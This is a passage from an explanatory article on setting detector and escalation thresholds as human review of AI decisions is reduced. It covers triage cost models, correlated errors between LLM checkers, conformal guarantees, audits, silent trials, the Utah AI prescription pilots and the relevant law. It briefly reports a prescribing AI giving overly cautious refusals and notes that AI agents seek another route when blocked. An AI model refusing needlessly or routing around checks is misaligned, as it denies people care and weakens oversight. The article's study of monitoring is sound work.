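Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish between these errors. In *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD*, the symptom checker Ada agreed with emergency physicians in 62% of 37 cases, and ChatGPT 3.5 agreed with them in 59%. But Ada's advice was unsafe in 14% of cases, and ChatGPT 3.5's was unsafe in 41%.

An invented example shows what happens when a team chooses thresholds to maximise accuracy. Of 10,000 patients, 500 need emergency care, 2,500 need to see a doctor within a day or two, and 7,000 have routine problems. The harm from each error, in arbitrary units, is as follows.

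| What the patient needs | Told "emergency" | Told "urgent" | Told "routine" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency care | 0 | 100 | 200 |
| Urgent care | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Routine care | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The system gives each patient an urgency score. Scores for emergency, urgent and routine patients follow bell curves with averages of 4, 2 and 0, each with a standard deviation of 1. Thresholds of 1.51 between routine and urgent and 3.80 between urgent and emergency sort the most patients correctly, but thresholds of 0.36 and 2.17 do the least harm.

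| | Most accurate thresholds | Least harmful thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Patients sorted correctly | 85% | 63% |
| Emergencies under-triaged | 211 of 500 | 17 of 500 |
| Urgent patients told "routine" | 785 of 2,500 | 126 of 2,500 |
| Routine patients told "urgent" | 454 of 7,000 | 2,411 of 7,000 |
| Patients sent to the emergency department needlessly | 89 | 1,186 |
| Total harm | 30,000 | 9,000 |

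The more accurate setting causes more than three times as much harm. Most of its accuracy comes from routine patients, who are numerous and lose little from a mistake, but it under-triages 42% of emergencies.

The best thresholds also depend on whose harms count. A crowded emergency department might put the harm from a needless visit at 10 units for an urgent patient and 11 for a routine one. The best emergency threshold would then rise to 2.70. Needless visits would fall to about 630, but the system would under-triage about 48 emergencies instead of 17.

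Suppose a clinic uses the most accurate thresholds, and a nurse phones all 2,300 or so patients whom the system calls urgent. If the nurse finds 90% of the emergencies among them, total harm is about 11,300 units, not counting the cost of the calls. If the clinic removes the nurse but keeps the thresholds, harm rises to 30,000. Switching to the least harmful thresholds lowers it to 9,000, but the emergency department sees 13 times as many people who don't need it, and its staff do the sorting that the nurse used to do by phone.

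## Choosing new thresholds as human review shrinks

A team that removes reviewers has to base the new threshold on how much harm each type of error does when the detector's decision to flag or not takes effect without review.

### Deriving the new threshold

The team starts by listing the jobs that people did and measuring each one while they are still doing it.

| What people did | What to measure before they leave | What could take over |
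|---|---|---|
| Confirmed or rejected flags | h and f | A stricter threshold, a second detector or a milder action |
| Looked at unflagged cases | u, on harmful cases below the threshold | A lower threshold, but only for harm that already scores fairly high |
| Corrected errors afterwards | The share of wrong actions reversed, and the delay | An appeal that still reaches a person |
| Supplied labels | The number of unflagged cases labelled each month | A random sample that people label |

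Next, the team estimates the harm the new action does when it is wrong. If a flag used to take ten minutes of an analyst's time and will now freeze a customer's account, C_F becomes the harm from a wrongful freeze, minus whatever a quick appeal would recover. C_M can change too, for example if reviewers used to spot incidents early and limit the damage.

The third step is to set limits on misses and false actions, preferably before anyone sees what the detector can achieve. The existing system's error rates are a natural starting point. This is one reason to measure h, f and u, even though they don't appear in the formula for a detector on its own. In the first worked example, the tool and reviewer together missed 21% of harmful cases and acted on 0.8% of harmless ones.

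Finally, the team takes the detector's ROC curve from labelled cases, discards every threshold that breaks a limit and picks the one with the lowest loss from the rest. In the example, no threshold meets both limits because the tool's d′ is too low. If the team relaxes its limits to 30% misses and 10% false actions, thresholds from 1.28 to 1.48 meet both. The lowest loss in that range is about 99,000 units, at 1.48, compared with 72,000 at the tool's best threshold without limits and 100,000 with the tool switched off.

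The team's limits therefore conflict with the losses it assigned to errors. A 30% miss rate would minimize the total loss only if each miss caused a loss of about 380 units instead of 100, and the team has to decide which figure it believes. A team that won't relax its limits has to keep human reviewers for some or all cases, add a second detector, or change the action.

### Sending only the doubtful cases to a person

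Muric and Minton propose a policy with two thresholds. The system clears cases below the lower threshold, acts on those above the upper one and sends those in between, the escalation band, to a person. They assume the reviewer never makes mistakes, and they leave the possibility of some errors being worse than others to future work, but reviewer mistakes and unequal weights for errors are both easy to add.

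We use the same losses as in the first worked example, 100 units for a miss and 10 for a false action, and assume that a reviewer confirms 95% of true flags and 5% of false ones. If a case has probability q of being harmful, the expected losses are as follows.

- Clearing it costs 100q.
- Acting on it costs 10(1 − q).
- Escalating it costs r + 0.5(1 − q) + 5q, or r + 0.5 + 4.5q.

Escalating has a lower expected loss than clearing when q is above (r + 0.5)/95.5. Acting has a lower expected loss than escalating when q is above (9.5 − r)/14.5. The table shows the results of applying both rules to the same 100,000 cases and the same tool, with a d′ of 2.

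| Cost of a review (r) | Clear below | Act above | Cases reviewed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 62% | 15,900 | 36,000 |
| 2 | 2.6% | 52% | 7,300 | 51,900 |
| 5 | 5.8% | 31% | 3,000 | 66,000 |
| 8 | 8.9% | 10.3% | 340 | 71,500 |
| More than about 8.2 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 0 | 71,600 |

As reviews become more expensive, the band between the two thresholds narrows until they meet at 9.1%, the single cut-off for the tool alone. Raising the lower threshold saves most of the labour. When r is 0.5, only about 80 of the 16,000 cases above the lower threshold score high enough for automatic action. Raising r to 5 removes about 12,900 reviews, but the system then clears 460 harmful cases without review, up from 164.

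In general, a band exists only if

r < (h − f) · C_M · C_F/(C_M + C_F).

A poor reviewer is therefore worth paying for only when reviews are cheap. If the reviewer confirms 60% of true flags and 30% of false ones, the band disappears once a review costs more than about 2.7 units.

Many teams have a fixed number of reviewers instead of a price per review. For this case, Muric and Minton set a review budget and look for the best pair of thresholds within it. If a team only wants to make the most correct decisions, people should review the cases closest to 50%. With the prices above, however, a review is worth most at 9.1%, where it saves 8.2 units before subtracting its own cost. A team that can review only 3,000 cases should use the thresholds in the row for r = 5, whatever it pays its staff.

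The choice of objective needs care because Muric and Minton's main formula maximises the number of harmful cases caught, which a system can achieve by acting on everything. They mention total correct decisions and weighted costs as alternatives, and either one avoids this problem.

These thresholds are probabilities, so they work only if the detector is calibrated, which means that about 6% of the cases it scores at 6% are harmful. Suppose a developer trains the detector on equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases and doesn't correct for the 1% base rate. A case that scores 62% then has only about a 1.6% chance of being harmful. With the thresholds for r = 0.5, the system would act automatically on about 10,500 harmless cases instead of 20. The developer can fix this error by dividing the odds by 99. To find other errors, the team has to group cases by score and compare the scores in each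 group with the share of cases labeled harmful, including groups below the lower threshold that reviewers no longer see.

### When a band has to meet a target

A team can also choose a threshold without calibrated probabilities, by trying candidates on labelled cases and testing the best one on new cases. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) do this for AI agents in *READY or Not*. They had 16 systems answer 750 audit questions about hospital patients' records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system also stated its confidence. The researchers accepted answers above a confidence threshold and assumed the rest would go to a clinician who is right 90% of the time.

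For each system, they used half the cases to find the threshold that needed the fewest reviews while exceeding the target by five percentage points, then tested it unchanged on the other half. A system qualified only if the lower end of its 95% confidence bound met the target. Across a range of targets, 95% of the policies qualified with the five-point margin, compared with 46% without it. A threshold that just meets a target on the data used to choose it will often fail on new data.

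| System | Accuracy alone, first half | Cases sent to review | Estimated accuracy with review | Qualified at 76% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | Only with every case reviewed |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but Sonnet 5 needed fewer reviews because its confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. GLM-5.2 met the target on average, but its lower bound was only 72.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro used just five different confidence values, so the only usable threshold sent everything to a clinician.

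None of the 16 systems reached 76% on the first half without review, so a hospital that set this target and then dismissed its clinicians would have no threshold that met it. The results also depend on the assumption that clinicians get 90% of escalated cases right. GPT-5.4's policy would stop qualifying if they got fewer than 80.5% right, and escalated cases may be harder than average. Chatrath and colleagues recommend reporting this break-even figure, which a team can compare with the measured accuracy of its own reviewers.

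They could try many thresholds on the same recorded answers because the agent had finished before anyone decided whether to review its work. But when a check blocks actions partway through a task, each block changes what the agent does next, so the team has to rerun the agent for each threshold it wants to compare.

### A second detector as the reviewer

If human review is too expensive, a second detector could check the first one's work, as auto mode's second stage does. Meyer and Kuchar give the best possible combined d′ for two detectors with unrelated errors as the square root of the sum of their squared d′ values. Two detectors with a d′ of 2 would therefore reach about 2.83 if the system combines their full scores. If the second detector passes on only a yes or no, some information is lost and the pair reaches about 2.6.

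The table adds a second detector with a d′ of 2 to the first worked example and leaves out that detector's running cost. The correlation is between the two detectors' scores among cases of the same kind, harmful or harmless.

| Arrangement | Total cost |
|---|---|
| First detector alone | 72,000 |
| Second detector, unrelated errors, full scores combined | 40,000 |
| Second detector, unrelated errors, yes or no only | 48,000 |
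| Second detector, correlation of 0.5, full scores combined | 59,000 |
| Second detector, correlation of 0.77, full scores combined | 67,000 |
| Human reviewer checking flags | 36,000 |

An independent second detector would recover most of what the reviewer contributed, but the benefit shrinks quickly if the same cases are difficult for both detectors. The figure of 0.77 is the average correlation that *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The 67,000 is only an illustration, because forecasting isn't detection and part of the correlation may come from events that nobody could have foreseen.

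Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers both accept the same false claim. If their error rates on false claims are p₁ and p₂ and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)).

If one checker misses 10% of false claims and another misses 5%, both miss 0.5% of them when their errors are independent, and 5% when the weaker checker misses every claim the better one misses. At a correlation of 0.25, roughly what the researchers measured between language models' answers, both miss 2.1%, about four times the independent rate.

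Using a second checker from a different model family helped little in their tests of 15 models. With one method of reading verdicts from the models' internal activity, it cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, shared errors were slightly more common between models from different families. The second checker's accuracy mattered at least as much as its family. The problem may also get worse, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations among more accurate models.

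Gorbett and colleagues also show how to find some shared errors without labels. They ask both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "this number is larger" and "this number is smaller". If both models accept both claims, they must have made the same mistake. The check misses cases where both models consistently choose the wrong side, so it gives only a minimum count of shared errors.

A second check may save money without improving accuracy much. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared cheap classifiers with language models at marking work against set criteria. When the classifier Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Some of these shared errors may reflect debatable human labels. Sending Jev's uncertain cases to a language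 model improved on the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. The language models cost at least 16 times as much as the classifiers, so using them only for uncertain cases could still be worthwhile.

A language model's own threshold can also move without anyone changing a setting. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations against a user's requirements. The researchers kept the recommendations and reviews the same but varied how much detail the recommending assistant gave about the checks it claimed to have made.

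| Assistant's account of its checks | Errors caught | Correct recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% |
| Short | 99% | 50% |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% |
| Detailed, with a further claim to have verified the key requirement | 100% | 60% |

The models' average d′ stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7, so the longer accounts mainly made them stricter. In the most susceptible model, the rate of wrongful rejections rose from 58% to 96%, while two Claude Opus models changed much less. Labelling each review with the restaurant it described cut that 96% rate to 65%. The evidence against every bad recommendation was visible, so the experiment doesn't show whether a long account could hide a subtler error.

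The researchers calculate that the detailed account would justify its extra rejections only if a miss were about 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. Half of their cases contained an error. If only 1% did, a miss would have to be about 1,500 times as harmful. A team that uses a language model as its second detector should therefore measure f again whenever it changes the format of the evidence, even if the model and the threshold stay the same.

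### Changing the action instead of the threshold

It is sometimes easier to make errors less harmful than less frequent. A bank that can't review suspicious payments could hold them overnight instead of refusing them. A messaging service could limit a suspect account to ten messages an hour instead of closing it.

Suppose a temporary hold causes a loss of 1 unit if the case is harmless and prevents 80% of the harm if it isn't. With the other losses unchanged, the system should hold a case when its probability of harm exceeds 1.2% and block it above 31%. For the 100,000 cases in the first worked example, the total loss without a reviewer is about 46,000, compared with 72,000 when the system can only block or do nothing.

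But a hold helps only if new information arrives before it ends, such as the customer reporting that they never made the payment. If nobody responds and the hold mostly delays the harm, preventing only 20% of it, the total cost is about 71,000.

The right threshold depends on which action can be reversed. If a block is easy to reverse, C_F falls and the system can block at a lower probability. If an AI agent's deleted files go to a recoverable folder, C_M falls instead, and the system can let more deletions through. If recovery reduces the harm of a wrong deletion from 100 units to 5, the probability that justifies a block rises from 9% to 67%.

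Asking the user is another alternative to blocking. In *Safety Sentry* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026), a small language model reads each action that an agent proposes and assigns probabilities to executing it, asking the user and refusing. If refusal is the most probable, the model refuses. Otherwise, it divides the probability of executing by the combined probability of executing and asking. It lets the action run if the result reaches a threshold and asks the user if it doesn't. Raising the threshold leads to more questions and fewer mistakes, but changing it doesn't affect which actions the model refuses.

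Under the researchers' guidelines, the agent should ask the user a question when an important detail is missing, the user's authority is unclear, the target is ambiguous, the agent hasn't checked the current state of the system, or the action is irreversible and has a large effect. Most of these conditions point to a specific question the user can answer, unlike a general warning about risk.

At a threshold of 0.68, the model asked about 5.05% of the actions it should have run without asking, and ran 4.96% of those it should have asked about. On an email service that the researchers had left out of training, these error rates rose to 16.5% and 7.7% at the same threshold. The researchers chose 0.68 using the test results, but a threshold of 0.65 chosen on separate data performed similarly.

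About a third of the test actions needed a question, probably far more than in routine work. If only 50 of 1,000 actions needed one and the other 950 were safe, the same error rates would produce about 48 needless questions and at most 48 useful ones. Users who find half the questions pointless may start to approve everything.

The best threshold also varied by service, from 0.78 for a password manager to 0.50 for a database and 0.38 for a ticketing system. Chen, Hu and Wang chose each threshold to minimise the sum of the two error rates, which ignores how much damage an error does. The differences must therefore come from how the model's probabilities are distributed in each service, though the researchers interpret them as caution rising with risk. A company that counted the harm from leaked passwords would probably want a threshold even higher than 0.78.

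### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

A threshold that misses 5% of harmful cases in a test may miss more in use, simply because the test cases happened to be easy. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, provide a method that allows for this without assuming that scores follow a bell curve. The team collects n labelled harmful cases and decides what miss rate, α, it can tolerate. It then chooses the highest threshold for which

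(misses among the n cases + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 treats the next harmful case as if the detector were certain to miss it. The method guarantees that the chance of missing the next harmful case is at most α if that case comes from the same population as the n labelled ones. In a test on images of gut polyps with a target of 10%, the average share of missed pixels over 1,000 random splits of the data was 9.9%.

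With 200 harmful cases and a target of 5%, the threshold may miss at most nine of them. With fewer than 19 cases, the only way to satisfy the rule is to flag everything. A target of 1% needs at least 99 harmful cases, and a target of 0.1% needs at least 999, which may be more than an organisation has ever recorded.

The guarantee holds on average over the possible sets of labelled cases. With 200 cases and nine misses, there is still about a 45% chance that this particular threshold has a true miss rate above 5%. An earlier method, Learn then Test, instead gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. For a single threshold on misses, a binomial calculation shows that a team with 200 cases can allow only four misses if it wants to be 95% confident that the true rate is no more than 5%. The team needs at least 59 cases to set any useful threshold at that confidence level.

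*Conformal Risk Training* (2025) points out that individual cases can exceed a limit that holds on average, and the same is true of groups. If 90% of harmful messages are in English and the detector misses 3% of them, it could miss 23% of the rest and still miss only 5% overall. A team that wants the limit to hold for each language needs enough harmful messages in each.

The tool in the examples would have to flag about 36% of harmless cases to keep misses to 5%. A team that also wants to limit false actions can use harmless cases to calculate a second limit on the threshold, then check whether any threshold satisfies both limits.

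The method works for misses because lowering the threshold can never create one. Total cost, however, can rise or fall as the threshold moves, and Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their guarantee can fail badly for such measures. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method to them, with a guarantee that depends on how much one additional case could change the result. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) applies a related method to choosing actions, where a more cautious policy doesn't necessarily reduce the expected loss.

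When a team removes reviewers, the assumption most likely to fail is that future cases will resemble the labelled ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the guarantee weakens as the two populations move apart. They can correct for a known change by giving more weight to labelled cases that resemble the new ones, but not for a kind of harm that is missing from the labelled set. A detector that misses 5% of familiar harmful cases will miss 14.5% of all harmful cases if a tenth of them are a new type of attack that it never catches. A change in the base rate alone wouldn't affect the guarantee, because the calculation uses only harmful cases, but it would affect precision and total cost.

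The labelled cases may be unrepresentative from the start. If they come from reviewers' records, they leave out harm that the reviewers missed, which is likely to be harder for the detector to catch too. Suppose the records omit a fifth of all harmful cases and the detector misses half of those. A threshold that misses 5% of the recorded cases would then miss 14% of all harmful cases. Records that contain only flagged cases are even worse, because the old threshold will appear to miss nothing.

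## Testing, auditing and approving each step towards autonomy

A team has to keep checking a threshold after launch, and the checks need labels that reviewers used to supply in their ordinary work. When radiologists report every chest X-ray, a hospital can compare their reports with later second readings. Nash and colleagues point out that these discrepancy audits disappear once AI reports normal X-rays on its own. Complaints will still reveal many wrongful actions, but few missed cases.

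### Re-reading cleared cases

Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the films that AI has classified as normal. They don't expect incident reports to be enough, because staff report few problems with medical devices.

If a share p of cleared cases are misses, a random sample of n cleared cases contains at least one miss with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Auditors therefore need to sample about 3/p cleared cases for a 95% chance of including a miss, which is about 300 cases if 1% are misses and about 3,000 if 0.1% are. If an audit of 300 cleared films finds no misses, the miss share could still be as high as about 1%, which would mean up to about 400 misses a year at a hospital that clears 40,000 films annually.

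Estimating the miss share takes many more re-readings than finding one miss. To estimate a share of 1% to within a quarter of a percentage point, the hospital would need about 6,100 re-readings. The re-readers also overlook things, especially on films the software got wrong. If they find only half of the misses, they must re-read 600 films instead of 300 to have the same chance of finding one.

Nash and colleagues also propose giving trainees some of the films that AI has cleared. Those readings could also serve as an audit if the hospital chose the films at random and a senior radiologist checked the doubtful ones.

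### Sampling near the threshold

Auditors can find more misses by sampling extra cases from just below the threshold, where misses are most common. In the first worked example, the tool works alone at a threshold of 2.15 and clears about 98,000 cases, of which 558 are misses. About 14,500 of the cleared cases score between 1 and 2.15 and include 399 of the misses, while the other 83,500 score below 1 and include 159.

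The table shows three ways to audit 1,000 of these cases. The last column is the standard error of the estimated number of misses.

| Cases scoring 1 to 2.15 | Cases scoring below 1 | Misses the audit finds, on average | Typical error in the estimate of 558 |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 150 (simple random sample) | about 850 | 6 | 230 |
| 500 | 500 | 15 | 190 |
| 900 | 100 | 25 | 370 |

The team has to reweight the results because the sample overrepresents high-scoring cases. With 500 cases from each group, each high-scoring case represents about 29 cleared cases and each low-scoring one about 167. If the audit finds 14 misses in the high-scoring group and one in the low-scoring group, the estimated total is 14 × 29 + 1 × 167, or about 570 misses. Without the weights, 15 misses in 1,000 would give an estimate of about 1,470.

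The 900–100 split finds the most misses but gives the worst estimate. Each low-scoring case represents about 835 others, so finding a single miss by chance greatly changes the estimated total. Cases near the threshold help a team decide whether to move it. A new kind of harm that the detector doesn't recognise at all will appear only among the low-scoring cases, so every audit should include a good number of them.

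### One threshold, two kinds of image

A threshold can also stop working because of a change elsewhere. Researchers ran Mia, a commercial program that scores mammograms from 0 to 1, on 55,916 examinations from the breast screening service in Grampian, in north-east Scotland. At the manufacturer's preset threshold of 0.1117, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% the service had recalled.

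The manufacturer used 16,204 local examinations, including 200 with confirmed cancer, to calculate a new threshold of 0.2938. This also revealed that Mia's recall rate had jumped on four of the five mammography machines, on a different date for each, after updates to the machines' own software. Monthly recall rates ranged from 8.3% to 13.2% before the updates and from 23.8% to 38.6% after them. Mia hadn't changed, and the first radiologist's recall rate had stayed in much the same range.

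The manufacturer eventually set one threshold for images from the old software, 0.2712, and another for images from the new, 0.4319. On 45,444 examinations that it hadn't used to set them, the two thresholds cut Mia's recall rate from 48.3% to 13.0%. The share of screen-detected cancers that Mia caught fell from 98.3% to 91.4%. The first radiologist had caught 86.1% of those cancers while recalling only 5.4% of the women, less than half of Mia's rate even with the corrected thresholds.

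A service could notice such a jump without labels by tracking the share of cases flagged each week. But if an update lowered the scores instead, the software would recall fewer women and miss more cancers, and managers might welcome the drop in recalls. Correcting the threshold requires labels, which Grampian had because two people had read every mammogram. A service that had stopped reading low-scoring mammograms would lack labels for the new images, and labels from its old images wouldn't be a substitute. Its radiologists would have to go back to reading every mammogram for a while.

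### Silent trials

Before a system acts alone, a team can run a silent trial. The system scores live cases and records what it would have done, but the record has no effect and staff don't see it. People handle every case as before, so the trial produces labels for cases above and below the threshold and can't cause automation bias.

The team should fix the software version and the threshold in advance, then compare each decision the system recorded with what staff decided and what happened later. An experienced person should settle the disagreements and also examine a random sample of the agreements, because the system and the staff may have made the same mistake. Because the trial stores every score, the team can also calculate how other thresholds would have performed. If it prefers one of those, it should test that threshold on new cases.

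The length of the trial depends on how often harm occurs. A team needs 59 harmful cases to show with 95% confidence that the system misses no more than 5% of them. If cancer is present in 0.8% of examinations, collecting 59 cases would take about 7,400 examinations on average. For a harm found in one case in 1,000, it would take about 59,000.

A silent trial can't show how people or AI agents would react to the system's decisions, because those decisions have no effect. Fraudsters don't change tactics and AI agents don't look for another route when nothing is blocked. The trial also can't show how many wrongful actions appeals would reverse, so the system still needs a gradual release.

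### Utah's acne pilot

Nolla Health's pilot in Utah is a recent example of staged release. In October 2026, the company began using AI to issue first prescriptions for acne, with the state's permission. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes the three stages. The last column gives the highest true error rate consistent, at 95% confidence, with finding no errors.

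| Patients | Physicians' role | Highest error rate compatible with no errors found |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient receives it | 3% |
| Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 0.6%, counting all 500 |
| After that | A physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect | 10%, if the month's sample contains 30 |

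Before moving to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes the second stage as covering roughly the next 500 patients, which would lower the 0.6% only slightly. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, told KSL that the company had also tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand.

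These targets are reasonable for mild acne and creams, but meeting them would be weak evidence that the system is safe for a riskier drug. If the drug seriously harmed 0.6% of patients, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of the 500 pilot patients were harmed, and about 60 of 10,000 patients would be. The agreement target is also loose, because a system with a true agreement rate of 92% would have about an 18% chance of reaching 95% among 100 patients.

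The third stage fixes the share of cases that physicians review, but not the number. With 300 prescriptions a month, the 10% sample would take ten months to reach 300 cases. If one prescription in 50 were wrong, more than half of the monthly samples would contain no errors. Reviewing every side effect helps, but patients may not report them, and a treatment that fails to work may not cause any.

Results from Doctronic's renewal pilot show that whether a system meets an agreement target can depend on how agreement is defined. Fierce Healthcare reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two considered renewal appropriate. If Nolla's 95% target applied, Doctronic's system would fail if only the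 first physician's agreement counted, but pass if either physician's did. In 1,000 requests, the first physician would have questioned about 65 of the 720 recommended renewals, and about 22 would have satisfied neither physician.

The severity of disagreements between an AI and clinicians matters, as well as how often they agree. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page says that Doctronic grades these disagreements by medical risk. Those reported ranged from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk, and the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews behind the published figures, but the state has started an independent review.

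Physicians considered 31% of Doctronic's refusals overly cautious, and the company told Fierce Healthcare that it could tune the system to approve more. That change may well be right, but it would move the threshold. The results from the first 250 patients apply to the old threshold, so the company should recalculate them for the new one, or restart the count if it can't.

Sources also differ on the next phase. The agreement requires physicians to review every decision for 1,000 patients after the fact, while Fierce Healthcare describes a 10% sample. Finding no errors in 1,000 cases would limit the true error rate to about 0.3%, but finding none in 100 would limit it only to 3%, no better than Nolla's first stage.

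### When to bring reviewers back

Nolla's targets determine when the pilot can advance to the next step. A team also needs rules for returning to an earlier step, and it should write them before launch, when nobody depends on the savings yet.

| Signal | Possible trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A change to the model, its instructions, the equipment or the written rules | Any change that could affect scores | Review every case until the threshold passes a new silent trial |
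| The share of cases flagged | A week outside the range seen in the silent trial | Review cases near the threshold while the team looks for the cause |
| Misses in a random audit of cleared cases | Five or more among 300 | Review every case |
| Serious harm | One case | Stop automatic decisions on similar cases |

The audit trigger, five or more misses in a monthly audit of 300 cases, suits a system with a tolerable miss share of 0.5%. At that rate, the chance of a false alarm would be only about 2% in any month and about 20% over a year. If the miss share rose to 2%, the audit would have about a 72% chance of setting off the trigger in the first month. The trigger is also a threshold the team has to choose, because a lower one would react faster but recall the reviewers more often when they aren't needed.

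To return to human review, a hospital whose software clears 600 films a day needs people who can read an extra 600 a day at short notice, or a plan for letting the films wait. If the reviewers have left and lost practice, the only safe response may be to stop the service. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can also force a retreat from autonomy, because it can end Doctronic's agreement at any time and for any reason.

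### Rules that require a person

A threshold that passes every test may still be illegal to use without human review. Britain's Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations require a human operator to sign off each X-ray report, and Nash and colleagues conclude that this prohibits autonomous reporting. The rules treat a report as a clinical evaluation, which includes judging what the image means for the patient. For example, a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. But a signature doesn't show how carefully the radiologist looked, so a hospital could comply with the law even if its reviewer catches very little. Nash and colleagues want professional bodies, regulators and patients to work out what level of safety would justify changing the law.

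In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ties authorisation to a device's intended use. It defines radiology triage software as a tool that alerts clinicians to urgent images but leaves every case in the queue for the usual reading. Authorisation for that use doesn't show that the same threshold is safe for clearing images. A manufacturer that wants to sell the software for clearing images needs a new authorisation, with evidence for that use, as the makers of IDx-DR had for diabetic eye screening. But the FDA generally doesn't regulate how doctors use an authorised device, so if a hospital stopped reading the low-scoring images, the main constraints would be state law, professional standards and the risk of being sued.

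Utah's pilots rely on temporary waivers of state rules, but federal law still applies. Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* describes an article on whether Doctronic's system should need FDA review as a medical device. Utah has been firmer about liability for mistakes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which covers the acne pilot, bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. That gives the company a reason to count C_F and C_M honestly. Nash and colleagues find no comparable framework for AI errors in British radiology.

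Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Nash and colleagues describe it as a right to opt out, but the EU's Court of Justice reads it more strictly, as a general ban with exceptions for contracts, specific laws and explicit consent. The conditions are tighter for health data. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result. Britain has since rewritten its version to allow more automated decisions, but it keeps strict limits on those that use health data.

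Adding a person to the process doesn't necessarily take a decision outside Article 22. In SCHUFA (2023), the Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision if lenders relied heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a reviewer who confirms nearly every flag may not count as human involvement. The article sets no minimum rate at which reviewers must catch errors, so records of h, f and u would help show that their review is real.

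Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include emergency patient triage and many medical devices, but not most content filters or coding agents. Providers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, override an output and stop the system. The oversight must suit the risk and the degree of autonomy. For most systems, Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each decision, and it sets no number of cases people must see or errors they must catch. For remote biometric identification, however, two people must normally verify a match before anyone acts on it.

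As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties from August 2, 2026 to the high-risk uses it lists, such as emergency triage, and from August 2, 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the first date to December 2, 2027 at the latest and the second to August 2, 2028 at the latest. A team planning a launch therefore needs to check which dates are in force.
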